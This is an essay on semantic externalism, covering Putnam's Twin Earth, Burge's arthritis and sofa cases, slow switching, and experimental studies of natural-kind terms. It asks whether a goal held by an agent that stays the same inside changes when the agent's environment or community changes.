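# Semantic externalism and whether an unchanged mind's goals change with its world

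## Content, goals and what it means for a mind to stay the same

Semantic externalism is the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on things outside the person who speaks or thinks, such as their surroundings, the habits of their community, and their history of dealing with both. The American philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge gave the best-known arguments for it in the 1970s. They were arguing against the view, which most people find natural and philosophers associate with Descartes, that a person's thoughts could be the same even if the outside world were completely different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content*, 51.1% of the analytic philosophers in a 2009 poll accepted or leaned towards externalism, 20% endorsed the opposing view, internalism, and the rest gave some other reply.

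Most of the debate concerns beliefs, but goals are about things too. If a thinker's surroundings help determine what its thoughts are about, they presumably also help determine what it wants. A mind that stayed exactly the same inside while its world changed could end up with a different goal. It could also go on wanting the old thing, which its new world does not contain, or there could be no fact about which of the two it wants.

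### Content, extension and satisfaction

The content of a thought, a goal or a word is what it is about. The content of a whole thought is the condition under which it is true or satisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* gives the example of a belief that water is a liquid at room temperature. The belief represents a certain substance as having a certain property, and it is true if the substance has that property. Content is separate from the attitude a thinker takes to it. Someone who believes that it is raining and someone who hopes that it is raining have different attitudes with the same content.

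The extension of a word or concept is the set of things it is true of. The extension of "rabbit", for example, is the set of all rabbits. Putnam used this example in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), but acknowledged that it idealises, because many words have no sharply defined set. Many plants, for instance, are neither clearly trees nor clearly not trees. Meaning also involves more than extension. If every creature with a heart also has a kidney, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension but different meanings. Extension still matters a great deal for goals, because whether someone who wants water has got it depends on which stuff the concept of water is true of.

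A goal's satisfaction conditions are the states of the world in which the goal is fulfilled. They can be hard to state even when the goal sounds simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) imagines Nora, who wants tea. Her desire is satisfied if she drinks a cup soon, but not if she owns a cup that she never drinks, and probably not if she drinks one in ten years. On what Farokhi Kakesh (2023), in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, calls the standard view, a desire that something be so is satisfied exactly when it is so. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting What You Want*, object that a person who wants to drink milk does not get what she wants by drinking spoiled milk. Their objection is about the way a desire comes true, and it leaves open the question of this section, which is what makes the desire one for milk in the first place.

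Beliefs and goals also differ in what should change when they fail to match the world. If an agent believes a tank is full when it is empty, the belief is mistaken and should change. If the agent wants the tank to be full when it is empty, the goal is not mistaken, and the remedy is to fill the tank. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

### Does the inside settle it?

Philosophers call a property intrinsic if it depends only on the thing that has it. A penny's shape is arguably intrinsic, since any exact duplicate of the penny would have the same shape. Being in someone's pocket is not intrinsic, because a perfect duplicate could be lying in the street. Internalists and externalists disagree about whether content is more like the penny's shape or more like its being in a pocket.

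Content internalism holds that what is inside a thinker settles the content of its thoughts, so exact duplicates must think the same things. Content externalism holds that two thinkers can be alike inside and still have thoughts with different content, because their surroundings, community or history differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) illustrates this with the words "chicory" and "endive", whose meanings are swapped between British and American English. Suppose a Briton and an American cannot tell the two salad greens apart and are the same inside in every relevant way. If each says that chicory is delicious, an externalist will say that they are talking about different vegetables.

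Externalists accept that what is inside a person's head matters to what that person thinks, but they deny that it always determines this by itself. Their view is compatible with thoughts being located in the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* recounts the philosopher Donald Davidson's comparison of thoughts with sunburn. A red patch counts as sunburn only if the sun produced it, yet the sunburn is on the skin. Externalism also claims more than that the world affects people. Radiation can give someone cancer, but having cancer is a condition of the body, and a duplicate of that body would have cancer too. Internalists can likewise accept that surroundings change thoughts by changing brains, but they deny that thoughts can differ without any internal difference.

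Many philosophers take an intermediate position, that thoughts have both wide content, which depends partly on the world outside the thinker, and narrow content, which depends only on the thinker's inner state. On this view, a goal's wide content could change while its narrow content stayed the same.

### The agent and the tank

Suppose an agent living by a lake on Earth has the standing goal "keep water in the tank", and it pumps more in when the level drops. A standing goal persists even when it isn't influencing behavior. For example, a wish for new skates can last for months and only occasionally lead to a visit to a shop.

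One night someone moves the agent, without its knowledge, to a planet whose lakes hold XYZ, a liquid that looks, tastes and behaves like water in every way the agent can check but is not H2O. Putnam invented XYZ for an argument about what the word "water" refers to, and the name abbreviates its long chemical formula. His human characters are mostly made of water, which complicates a story about exact duplicates, so assume that the agent contains none. The agent wakes beside a lake and a tank just like the old ones, sees that the tank is low, and starts the pump. By noon the tank is full of XYZ. What is the agent's goal now?

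One answer is that the agent keeps its old goal, which was to keep water in the tank. Water is H2O and the tank holds none, so every litre the agent pumps is a small failure that it cannot detect. An internalist will also say that the goal has survived, but because inner state determines content and the move did not change the agent's inner state. A native of the new planet with the same inner state would then have to share the goal, despite never having come across H2O. So the internalist will probably say that the goal was always for any liquid that looks and behaves in the right way, as XYZ does. Two people can therefore agree that the goal survived the move and disagree about whether the agent is achieving it.

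Another answer is that the agent acquires a new goal, though few externalists think this would happen overnight. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* reports Burge's view that a sudden move would not typically change contents straight away. The literature calls the supposed gradual change slow switching. Once the change is complete, the tank of XYZ satisfies the goal and a delivery of H2O from Earth would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* describes several forms the change might take. The new concept could replace the old one. It could join the old one, so that "water" stands for H2O when a traveller talks about childhood and for XYZ when the same traveller orders a drink. Or the new concept could be broader and true of both liquids.

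The remaining answer is that the goal is indeterminate, because nothing about the agent, its past or its surroundings makes it a goal for H2O rather than for XYZ. This differs from the agent having the broader concept just mentioned, which would give it a goal with definite satisfaction conditions, since either liquid would do. If the goal is indeterminate, there may be no answer to whether the tank of XYZ satisfies it.

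### Other things that can change

The agent and its tank can change in many ways without changing what the goal is about. If the tank on Earth leaks dry overnight, the agent's goal is the same but is now unachieved. If silt blocks the pipe from the lake and the agent comes to believe that a nearby well is the better source, it may want the well pump repaired for the first time, but as a means to the same end, water in the tank. If the tank is full and the agent sits idle all afternoon, its goal is still the same even though its behaviour has changed. On the most widely held theory of desire, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about, and an agent can have a disposition while doing nothing.

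If an engineer instead alters the agent so that it aims to keep oil in the tank, the content of its goal changes. So does nearly everything else, including what the agent looks for, where it goes and when it stops.

The relocated agent is puzzling because it shows none of the usual signs of a changed goal. It makes the same movements, by the same lake as far as it can tell, and stops at the same mark on the gauge. Whether it is doing the same thing depends on the description, since it still runs a pump until the gauge reads full but no longer fetches water, as it did on Earth. Some arguments for narrow content start here. A writer on Earth can get water by turning on a tap, and the writer's duplicate on the other planet cannot. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the two would get the same results if they stood in the same place, so it seems wrong to credit either with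 a power that the other lacks. Burge disputes this inference because we normally judge what a thing can do relative to its normal environment. Either way, we cannot tell which goal the agent has from a neutral description of its behaviour, because that behaviour fits all the answers equally well.

### Three ways of staying unchanged

In the story, the agent stays the same inside. This could mean at least three things, and an argument that works for one meaning may fail for another.

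Saying that a mind has stayed the same could mean only that it is an exact duplicate of something at one moment. On arrival, the agent matches itself as it was just before it left. It might also match a native who has tended a tank of XYZ for years and whose memories, though they come from other lakes, are stored in exactly the same form. Two minds can therefore be the same at an instant and have quite different pasts. In the extreme case, Davidson's Swampman, lightning happens to produce a perfect replica of Davidson in a swamp. The replica has no past, and Davidson held that it would have no thoughts at all. Most philosophers instead compare a duplicate who has always lived on Earth with one who has always lived on the other planet. If the two differ in content, then inner state does not settle content, but this does not yet show what happens to a mind that starts on one planet and goes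 to the other.

An agent can also have a fixed program and a growing memory. The way it works never changes, but it stores new records, such as the level this morning, the taste of the lake, and the day the pump jammed. After a year on the new planet, most of its recent records come from encounters with XYZ. Strictly speaking, this agent has changed inside, so an internalist could reply that the new records might have brought new content with them. But a counterpart that stayed on Earth and had a year of experiences that seemed just the same would have stored records of the same form, and the two would match inside every day. If their goals nevertheless differ by the end of the year, the form of the records cannot explain the difference, and the explanation must lie at least partly in what they are records of.

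The last case is the wholly fixed system, in which nothing inside changes over time, including stored records. Taken strictly, this would prevent the system from running a pump, so the description has to allow signals that pass through without leaving a trace. A simple float valve comes close. It opens when the water level falls and closes when it rises, and after ten years it carries no mark, apart from rust, of what has flowed past it.

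The difference between the last two could determine whether a move changes a goal at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane Heal suggested in 1998 that on Putnam's theory a switch happens when remembered specimens from the new environment become the standard for what counts as "water". In the first few days, the traveller's specimens would come from both places, including last week's bath on Earth and the glass now on the table. Later, the new ones would predominate. If content changes this way, the change requires a memory that grows. A wholly fixed system would never acquire the new specimens, so its goal, if it has one, could stay attached to the old liquid for ever.

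Other accounts do not depend on memory. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) describes a coin detector built for American quarters and then installed in a drinks machine in Panama, where a local coin of the same size and weight sets it off. The mechanism is unchanged, but Dennett argued that the American quarter now counts as the slug, because the people who use the machine want it to accept the Panamanian coin.

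## How physical surroundings fix content: Putnam's Twin Earth

The best-known argument for content externalism began as an argument about the meanings of words. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, Putnam argues that two assumptions behind traditional theories of meaning cannot both be true. The first is that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain psychological state. Such states include memories and dispositions, but only those a thinker could be in whatever else existed. Being jealous of a rival is excluded because it requires a rival to exist. The second is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of, so words with the same meaning must have the same extension.

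Together these assumptions imply that a speaker's psychological state determines the extension of their words, because the state determines the meaning and the meaning determines the extension. To show that the assumptions cannot both be true, Putnam needed only one case in which two speakers are in exactly the same psychological state but use a word with different extensions, and he used a science-fiction example.

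### The two Oscars

Twin Earth is a planet so like Earth that some of its people speak English. But its lakes and rain are a different liquid, XYZ, which the inhabitants call "water". If a spaceship from Earth landed there, the crew would at first suppose that "water" meant the same on both planets. After analysing the liquid, they would report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ. Putnam saw nothing mysterious in the word having different meanings in the two places, as "chicory" does in Britain and America.

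Someone who knows chemistry is in a different psychological state from someone who does not, so Putnam moved the story back to 1750, when nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. He supposed that Oscar1, a typical English speaker on Earth, had an exact duplicate on Twin Earth, Oscar2, with the same appearance, feelings and interior monologue. Even so, Putnam held, Oscar1's word "water" was true of H2O and Oscar2's was true of XYZ. Their scientific communities would have needed about fifty years to discover that the two men understood the word differently. If that is right, a speaker's psychological state does not determine a word's extension. Putnam gave a further example about elms and beeches, which depends on experts in the community, and concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

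The example does not show which assumption to give up. We could say that "water" has the same meaning on both planets but different extensions, which is how we treat "I" when two people use it. Putnam thought this was wrong for "water" and preferred to count the extension as part of the meaning. This choice matters little for goals, since the extension differs between the Oscars either way.

### Samples and the "same liquid" relation

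Putnam explains why Oscar1's word would have been true only of H2O, even though he had never heard of hydrogen, by describing how someone might teach the word. A teacher points to a glass and says "this liquid is called water". The word is then true of whatever is the same liquid as the sample in the glass. For Putnam, two things are the same liquid if both are liquids and they agree in important physical properties. Normally these are what the liquid ultimately consists of and how those constituents combine to produce its look and taste. Oscar1 only has to have samples and intend his word for whatever is the same liquid as they are, and he can do this without knowing what the important properties are.

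Typical local samples set the standard for what counts as water, so no single sample matters very much. If the glass turns out to contain gin, the teacher will withdraw the lesson, because the teacher assumed that the glass held the same liquid as most of what people had been calling "water". If someone had smuggled a jug of XYZ into Oscar1's kitchen, Oscar1 would have mistakenly called it water.

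Putnam also asked what the word applies to when we talk about situations that never arose. Suppose the lakes of Earth had always held XYZ. Would they have held water? There are two rules that the teacher might have had in mind:

- *Floating rule:* for every possible world W and everything x in W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the sample in W.
- *Anchored rule:* for every possible world W and everything x in W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the sample in the actual world.

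Those lakes would have held water under the floating rule but not under the anchored rule, which Putnam thought is the one we intend. The American philosopher Saul Kripke had reached a similar view and called words that work this way rigid. Putnam said that "water" has an unnoticed indexical component, like "here" or "now", so it is true of stuff suitably similar to the stuff around here.

The two rules would give the agent with the tank different goals. Under the floating rule, the goal would amount to "keep the local lake liquid in the tank", and XYZ would satisfy it as soon as the agent arrived. Under the anchored rule, the goal would be to get more of the substance the agent's samples came from. The morning after the move, those samples are all from Earth, so the agent still wants H2O and is failing to get it. But Putnam's argument leaves open how long Earth should keep counting as "around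 here" for someone who has left it.

### When the samples are not all alike

All this assumes that most of the samples are the same liquid. Putnam said that if they are not, one of a series of fallback conditions applies. If the things we call "water" had turned out to share only superficial properties, anything with enough of those properties would have been water. He thought this had happened with some diseases, whose cases share only a cluster of symptoms, whereas cases of tuberculosis share an underlying cause.

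Jade falls in between. The word applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have the same unusual texture. Jadeite contains sodium and aluminium, while nephrite contains calcium, magnesium and iron. If H2O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, there would likewise have been two kinds of water, and the spaceship's crew would have reported finding the XYZ kind.

Korman (2006), in *What Externalists Should Say About Dry Earth*, restates these conditions as a list of conditionals. If the samples turn out to be uniform, "water" applies to everything with their composition and to nothing else. If they turn out to be highly varied, it applies to anything superficially like water. If it turns out that people only imagined water, the word applies to anything with the features that water seemed to have. The speaker's intentions determine the list, but which conditional takes effect depends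 on the environment. I find this the clearest way to see how duplicates could differ in content, since both Oscars would have the same list.

Putnam also accepted that what counts as "important" depends on one's interests, so "water" might mean chemically pure water in one context and the stuff in Lake Michigan in another. He allowed that someone may sometimes call XYZ water "if one is using it as water". This concession matters a lot for goals. If the agent wants the tank full only so that a turbine will turn, and XYZ turns it just as well, the difference in chemistry may not be important in the relevant sense.

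Putnam applied his account to artefacts as well as natural substances. He borrowed an example from Rogers Albritton, in which we discover that pencils are, and always have been, living organisms. Putnam thought we could then say that pencils are organisms, so "pencil" refers to whatever has the same nature as the local examples, rather than simply meaning an artefact for writing with. He thought a few words, such as "hunter" (one who hunts), work almost entirely by description. A goal that an agent could state entirely in such words would depend much less on where the agent was.

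### Why the discovery of chemistry changed nothing

Putnam held that "water" had the same extension in 1750 as in 1950, although people had learned in between what water is. The opposing view is that a word like "gold" means whatever passes the current tests for gold, so its extension changes whenever the tests improve.

Against this, Putnam imagined a piece of metal that nobody in Archimedes' day could have distinguished from gold but a modern laboratory easily could. Archimedes would have called it gold, but Putnam thought he would have been mistaken, because Archimedes' word referred to stuff with the same hidden structure as the normal local examples. Archimedes could in principle have had evidence of the mistake. The metal might have separated into two others when melted, and watching this could have shown him that it behaved unlike everything else he called gold. If he had been told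 about the difference in structure, he would surely have agreed that the metal was not gold.

Putnam also appealed to scientific practice. Scientists talk as if later theories generally describe the same things as earlier theories, but better. He argued that we can explain how scientists communicate their results across changes of theory only if this is right. This argument will not persuade someone who thinks that truth makes sense only within a theory, but Putnam thought such a person should stop talking about extensions altogether.

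The case of water is parallel. An English speaker in 1750 might have called a glass of XYZ "water", while a speaker in 1850 would have refused. The standard for being water was the same in both years, but the first speaker would have falsely believed that XYZ was the same liquid as that in Lake Michigan, and the second would have known that it was not.

If the relocated agent runs a chemical test and learns that its tank is full of XYZ, this discovery does not give it a new goal on Putnam's account. If it wanted H2O before the test, it still does, and now knows that it has been failing to get it. Better tests alone would not change the content of its goal, but that content might change if the new knowledge led the agent to care about different properties or to get its samples from somewhere else.

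### From words to thoughts and goals

Colin McGinn extended the argument from words to thoughts in 1977. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of this extension, someone on Earth in 1750 who sincerely says "water quenches thirst" expresses a belief that is true if and only if H2O quenches thirst. The speaker's duplicate on Twin Earth uses the same words to express a belief that is true if and only if XYZ quenches thirst. The two beliefs are different because their truth conditions differ.

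This moves rather quickly from what a sentence means to what a person believes. Burge gave two arguments for this step in 1982, and Dierig rejects both in *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited* (2025). The first is that a native of Twin Earth could not have acquired the concept of water, because the native has never encountered water and has no word that translates ours. Dierig objects that this relies on a theory of how people acquire concepts that Burge did not defend. The second is that if the native did have beliefs about water, many of them would be false, such as the belief that there is some within a kilometre. Yet the native came by these beliefs just as we came by ours and gets on just as well with them. Dierig answers that people can get on well with false beliefs. If the liquid near Oscar's house were really XYZ, his belief that it was water would be false, but he could still drink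 it and live.

Dierig thinks a different argument works. Its premises are that people believe what a sentence states if they sincerely assent to it on reflection, and that a correct translation of a true sentence must also be true. When a Twin Earth speaker says "there is water within one kilometre", the sentence is true because XYZ is nearby. The identical English sentence is false of that place, so it cannot be the right translation. The speaker's belief is therefore about XYZ. An internalist might reply that each duplicate has both beliefs but can express only one. By the same reasoning, though, people who cannot tell elms from beeches would have a belief about beeches every time they had one about elms.

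The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts desires and intentions, as well as beliefs, among the states that externalism is about. If Oscar2 asks for water every day of his life and gets a glass of XYZ each time, translating his request as one for H2O would mean that he never got what he asked for. It seems far better to say that he wanted XYZ. I would not call this a proof, because people can be content without getting what they wanted, much as Dierig's Oscar can thrive on a false belief.

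People on Twin Earth, who have no water, lack the concept of water, but it does not follow that everyone who has the concept must have encountered water. Ball (2007), in *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession*, discusses an example of McGinn's in which hydrogen and oxygen exist but never combine. Chemists there could still work out that the two might form H2O, and so gain a concept of it. They could presumably want some, too, which means an agent with enough theory can have goals about things its surroundings have never contained.

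### Objections

The simplest way to resist Putnam is to argue that XYZ would be water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Peter Unger's 1984 suggestion that it might be a kind of water, depending on how one fills in the details. It also reports Tim Crane's 1991 argument, about a related example of Burge's, that there is no reason to credit two thinkers with different concepts if they have exactly the same dispositions. Applied to the Oscars, who would both accept a glass of either liquid, this suggests that they share a single concept that is true of both liquids.

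An externalist can reply that the Oscars' dispositions go beyond what they would do with a glass today. If Putnam was right about Archimedes, each Oscar is also disposed to stop calling something "water" if it turns out to differ in structure from his usual samples. Both men share this disposition, but it would lead Oscar1 to reject XYZ and Oscar2 to reject H2O. The reply works only if ordinary speakers would behave this way.

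Gabriel Segal's objection, published in 2000, concerns a planet with no such liquid at all. On Dry Earth, people internally identical to us suffer a permanent illusion of rivers, rain and running taps. As Korman recounts the argument, externalists have two unattractive options for what these people's word "water" applies to. They could say that it applies to anything with the right superficial features, but that would be an arbitrary exception to their usual account. Or they could say that nothing could possibly be what these people call water. That seems wrong, because if the illusion ended and a clear, drinkable liquid began to fall from the sky, the people of Dry Earth would surely be right to call it water.

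Korman takes the first option and denies that it is arbitrary. This sort of externalism is about concepts of natural kinds, and it has never implied that concepts such as *food* or *shelter* work in the same way. A concept with no actual instances is not a concept of a natural kind either. I think this defence shows that the position is consistent. But it also means that a thinker's own description of water settles the content when the environment contains nothing for the concept to refer to, so Putnam's slogan about the head cannot hold in every case. Segal has tentatively accepted only one kind of wide content, the reference of singular concepts, such as those we express with proper names.

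Farkas (2003), in *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?*, raises a more general worry. Suppose that all the cracks one person ever sees happen to be less than half a centimetre deep, all the cracks another person sees happen to be deeper, and neither person cares about depth. Nobody would conclude that one has a concept of shallow cracks and the other a concept of deep ones. Farkas infers that a feature of our samples does not enter our concepts merely because it "happens to be there"; it has to matter to us. The composition of water can therefore affect the Oscars' concepts only if they regard composition as relevant to what counts as water, and whether they do is a fact about what is inside them.

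Farkas accepts that the Oscars might intend "water" to refer to whatever has the structure of *this* liquid, and that their words would then have different extensions. But she compares this with "I", which also refers to a different person when each Oscar says it. Nothing in their surroundings causes that difference, since Oscar1 would refer to himself wherever he was.

I think the comparison counts against her view. If Oscar1 had grown up on Twin Earth, his "I" would still have referred to Oscar1, but his "water" would have referred to XYZ. She suggests that internalists could explain other indexicals through the thinker's relation to himself, so that "this liquid" becomes something like "the liquid near me", but which liquid is near him still depends on which planet he is on.

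Her point about cracks is harder to answer, and it applies directly to the agent with the tank. If nothing in the agent makes hidden structure matter to it, so that it would keep pumping XYZ even after a full chemical report, there is little reason to say that its goal was for H2O rather than for either liquid. Samples from Earth would not be enough to exclude XYZ from the goal.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued in 1995 that reactions to such stories are at most data for "ethnoscience", the study of how people ordinarily think about the world, and that the study of how minds work will proceed independently. Externalists can answer that some theories of content not built on intuitions about Twin Earth also make content depend on the environment, such as those that appeal to the information a state carries or to its biological function.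 They can also concede that psychology may well be able to explain why the agent pumps without mentioning H2O or XYZ, but we would still want to know whether the tank contains what the agent was trying to put in it.

A newer objection comes from the philosophy of science. Putnam later distanced himself from Kripke's belief in essences, the underlying natures that a kind is supposed to have in every possible world. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that he was right to do so, because essences do not fit the way scientists classify things, but that without them he was no longer entitled to his verdict about Twin Earth. His best defence is probably to appeal to what is important to us, which makes the verdict depend partly on our interests.

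### What people say when asked

Putnam presented his verdict as fairly obvious, and Burge thought it too obvious to need an argument. Psychologists and philosophers have since asked other people whether they agree.

*Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* (2025) describes four experiments that the psychologist Barbara Malt published in 1994. In one, participants estimated how much H2O there was in various liquids, some that people call "water" and some that they do not. Their average estimates were 91% for tea and 83% for salt water, although salt water is presumably water and tea is not. So the proportion of H2O cannot be the only thing that guides how people use the word. This is weaker evidence against Putnam than it may seem, because he allowed that impurities matter in some contexts and not in others, and both liquids consist mostly of H2O. A better test would use a liquid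 that resembles water perfectly but contains no H2O.

Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020) ran that test in *Water is and is not H2O*. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each participant read about a liquid, a metal or an animal on Twin Earth that lacked the inner nature of water, gold or tigers. It looked and behaved like the familiar thing in half the stories but not in the other half. Participants then chose among three statements: that it was water (or gold, or a tiger), that it was not, or that there was a sense in which it was but also a sense in which, ultimately, it was not truly water at all. When the appearance was the same, they answered as follows.

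| | Both, in different senses | Is one | Is not one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |

Only a minority of participants gave Putnam's answer each time. When the liquid did not even look like water, 81% said it was simply not water, so they were not just choosing the most complicated option.

In a second experiment, 182 people rated the two halves of the mixed statement separately on a scale from 1 to 7. For things with the familiar appearance, the averages were 4.73 for "there's a sense in which it is" and 4.39 for "there's a sense in which it is not". Both are slightly above the midpoint of 4. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have used the mixed statement to express a borderline judgment, as one might say that a five-foot-eleven man is tall in a sense and not tall in a sense.

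Researchers disagree about how to explain such answers. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon, in *Ambiguous Reference* (2016), argue that words like "water" have two readings, one that depends on causal history and one that depends on description, and that the conversation determines which applies. The three experiments in *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), by Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä, suggest a more gradual pattern, in which participants considered both appearance and underlying nature and were more willing to apply a word the more closely a new sample resembled the standard ones. *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) tested the idea of two readings on 600 people with three sets of questions and did not confirm it. On present evidence, I think appearance clearly matters to ordinary speakers, but it is unsettled whether this is because the words are ambiguous.

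These findings undermine any argument that assumes everyone shares Putnam's reaction. They also weaken the reply to Crane, which assumed that speakers would withdraw the word "water" once they learned about the structure, because many participants knew about the structure and withdrew the word only in part.

But externalism is a theory of what fixes content, not of what people say about it. Martí (2023), in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*, points out that these studies collect initial reactions to short stories, and Archimedes' initial reaction to the strange metal would have been wrong. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) argues that we should test theories of reference against how people use words, not their intuitions, and that contradictory answers may come from people who have not mastered the word. Cohnitz and Haukioja, in *Variation in Natural Kind Concepts*,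 add that it is far from clear what sort of variation between speakers would count against externalism. Putnam himself expected people in 1750 and 1850 to apply "water" differently. Even if everyone agreed that XYZ was partly water, the word's extension could still depend on what had been in the lakes.

Context affected people's judgments, which seems to be the finding most relevant to goals. Tobia and colleagues told some of another 456 participants that a university had to provide students with water for a practical test, and told others that a town required residents to get approval before building home pools of water. They used similar stories for gold and tigers. People were more willing to count the Twin Earth version as the real thing under the town's rule than under the university's. A story about genetically modified salmon produced the same pattern, both online and among 193 graduate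 students, most of them at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. This fits Putnam's remark that importance depends on our interests, and a goal usually involves interests. If the agent wants the tank full for a chemistry class, XYZ probably won't do, but if it wants somewhere to swim, XYZ may be enough.

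## How a community fixes content: Burge's arthritis case

Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. He knew only that each was a common deciduous tree, so his concept of an elm was the same as his concept of a beech. Yet his word "elm" referred to elms and his word "beech" to beeches. Putnam argued that this did not require a difference in his mind. He imagined a Twin Earth where people have swapped the two words. His duplicate there would have the same mind in every respect but would mean beeches by "elm".

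Putnam's explanation was that speakers divide the work of using words, which he called the division of linguistic labour. Some people wear gold rings, some sell them, and a few can tell whether a ring really is gold. Someone who wants a real gold ring needs the word "gold" but can leave the testing to others. Putnam compared such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, rather than a hammer, which one person can use. "Chair" needs no experts, and neither did "water" before there was chemistry, so the case of the two Oscars in 1750 doesn't illustrate the division of linguistic labour.

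Goals can also depend on this arrangement. A gardener who cannot recognise an elm can still want one by the gate. If the nursery delivers a beech, she has not got what she wanted, even if she never finds out.

### The patient with a pain in his thigh

In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) argued in three steps that a thinker's community helps determine the content of thoughts as well as the meanings of words.

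The first step describes a patient, whom later writers often call Bert. Bert is a rational, competent speaker of English with many beliefs about arthritis, most of them true. He believes he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that arthritis is better than liver cancer. He also believes, falsely, that it has spread to his thigh. When he tells his doctor this, the doctor replies that it is impossible because arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints. Bert is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

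In the second step, we imagine that Bert's life had gone the same way physically from birth until he told the doctor about his fear. He has the same ailments and sensations, makes the same movements, and hears and says the same words at the same times. In both versions he picked up the word "arthritis" from casual conversation or reading, and nobody discouraged him from applying it to his thigh. The only difference is that in the imagined community, doctors and informed laymen apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments too, including the one in Bert's thigh, and dictionaries define it that way.

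The third step is to judge what Bert would be thinking in that community. Burge held that he would lack some, and probably all, of the beliefs about arthritis that he actually has. The local word does not mean arthritis, Bert would have no other word that does, and it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept. He would instead have a broader concept, which philosophers call "tharthritis". His fear that he had tharthritis in his thigh would be correct, whereas his actual fear is mistaken. This difference does not depend on the doctor's correction, since, as Burge pointed out, Bert could have died as soon as he mentioned his fear.

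Burge did not offer this as a proof. Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, notes that internalists can interpret the second situation differently, but only if they reinterpret much of what people ordinarily say.

The argument is not specific to diseases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on internalism and externalism, Burge thought he could have used a word for an artefact, a color, a social role or an action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains why, using a general version of the argument that Burge published later. This version requires only that people can think about a kind of thing without knowing everything about it. We can then imagine surroundings in which something they say mistakenly would be true, because their word stands for a slightly different kind of thing there. They could not think about the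 original kind in those surroundings unless they had acquired the original concept some other way.

### What deference does

Deference is a speaker's willingness to let other people, often experts, settle what the speaker's words apply to. Bert defers equally in both communities, so deference alone cannot explain why his thoughts differ. It makes the content of his thoughts depend on how other people use the word "arthritis", and the two communities use it differently.

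Bert's doctor corrects him without examining his thigh, because the question is whether an ailment of that sort counts as arthritis, and for that the doctor can rely on a dictionary. By contrast, an assayer asked whether a ring is gold tests the ring, and the result could be wrong, because on Putnam's account the structure of the metal makes it gold.

The arthritis case also reverses Putnam's story about 1750, because the ailments are the same in both communities and the usage differs, whereas Putnam's communities used "water" in the same way for different liquids. Burge (1982), in *Other Bodies*, thought that a person who had dealings with water and a few elementary true beliefs about it could probably have the concept without any other speakers. He found it incredible that someone who knew as little chemistry as an ordinary person could have it with neither water nor other speakers around.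 But Bert's dealings with his own ailments are the same in both communities, so they cannot determine whether he is thinking about arthritis or tharthritis. A goal concerning water might change when its owner moves to another planet, but a goal concerning arthritis might change without its owner going anywhere, if the community's usage changed.

Burge did not think that a community's agreement always settles what a thought is about. Sawyer describes a case Burge published in 1986, about a man who knows what people say about sofas but suspects that they are really works of art or religious objects. He proposes sensible tests, which would show that he is wrong. His counterpart lives in an imagined world where the things that look like sofas really are works of art or religious objects, and most would collapse if anyone sat on them. The two men are alike inside and neither misunderstands the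 language, yet they are thinking about different things. Burge concluded that even the most competent speakers can agree on a description of sofas and be mistaken. Sawyer concludes from all these cases that the things a concept refers to help make it the concept it is.

### When the word widens

Suppose that Ruth, who is not ill herself, wants arthritis cured. When she forms this goal, doctors use "arthritis" only for inflammation of the joints, but Ruth, like Bert, has never learned this. Over the next twenty years, doctors gradually extend the word to other rheumatoid ailments, including Bert's. Ruth never hears of the change and stays the same inside. Then a new drug cures everyone's inflamed joints but does nothing for ailments in the thigh. Has Ruth got what she wanted?

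Burge's argument does not settle this, because the Bert who thinks about tharthritis has lived all his life among people who use the word broadly, whereas Ruth formed her goal under the narrow usage.

We also need to know why the doctors began to use the word more widely. The philosopher Åsa Wikforss objects that Burge's story allows the second community to be our own in the future, after researchers have discovered that arthritis can affect ligaments as well as joints. The two communities would then have different theories about the same disease, and Bert would have the same concept in both. Sawyer replies that Burge stipulated that, in Bert's actual community, "arthritis" correctly applies only to joints. Bert having a false belief is different from the community having a false theory, even though people in the middle of such a dispute may be unable to tell which is the case.

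This difference bears on whether Ruth's goal has changed. If the doctors discovered that the disease they had always called arthritis also attacks thighs, then her goal covered thighs from the start. The drug does not fully achieve that goal, but the goal is the same. Ruth may have acquired a new goal only if the doctors made no such discovery and just found it convenient to use one word for a larger group of ailments.

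On one reading, her goal has changed. Her word "arthritis" means whatever competent speakers around her mean by it at the time, so her goal now includes thighs, and the drug only partly achieves it. This reading fits how other people would understand her. If she tells a doctor today that she wants arthritis cured, the doctor will assume she is using the word as everyone else does. It also fits Burge's view that people who speak a language take on responsibility to its conventions.

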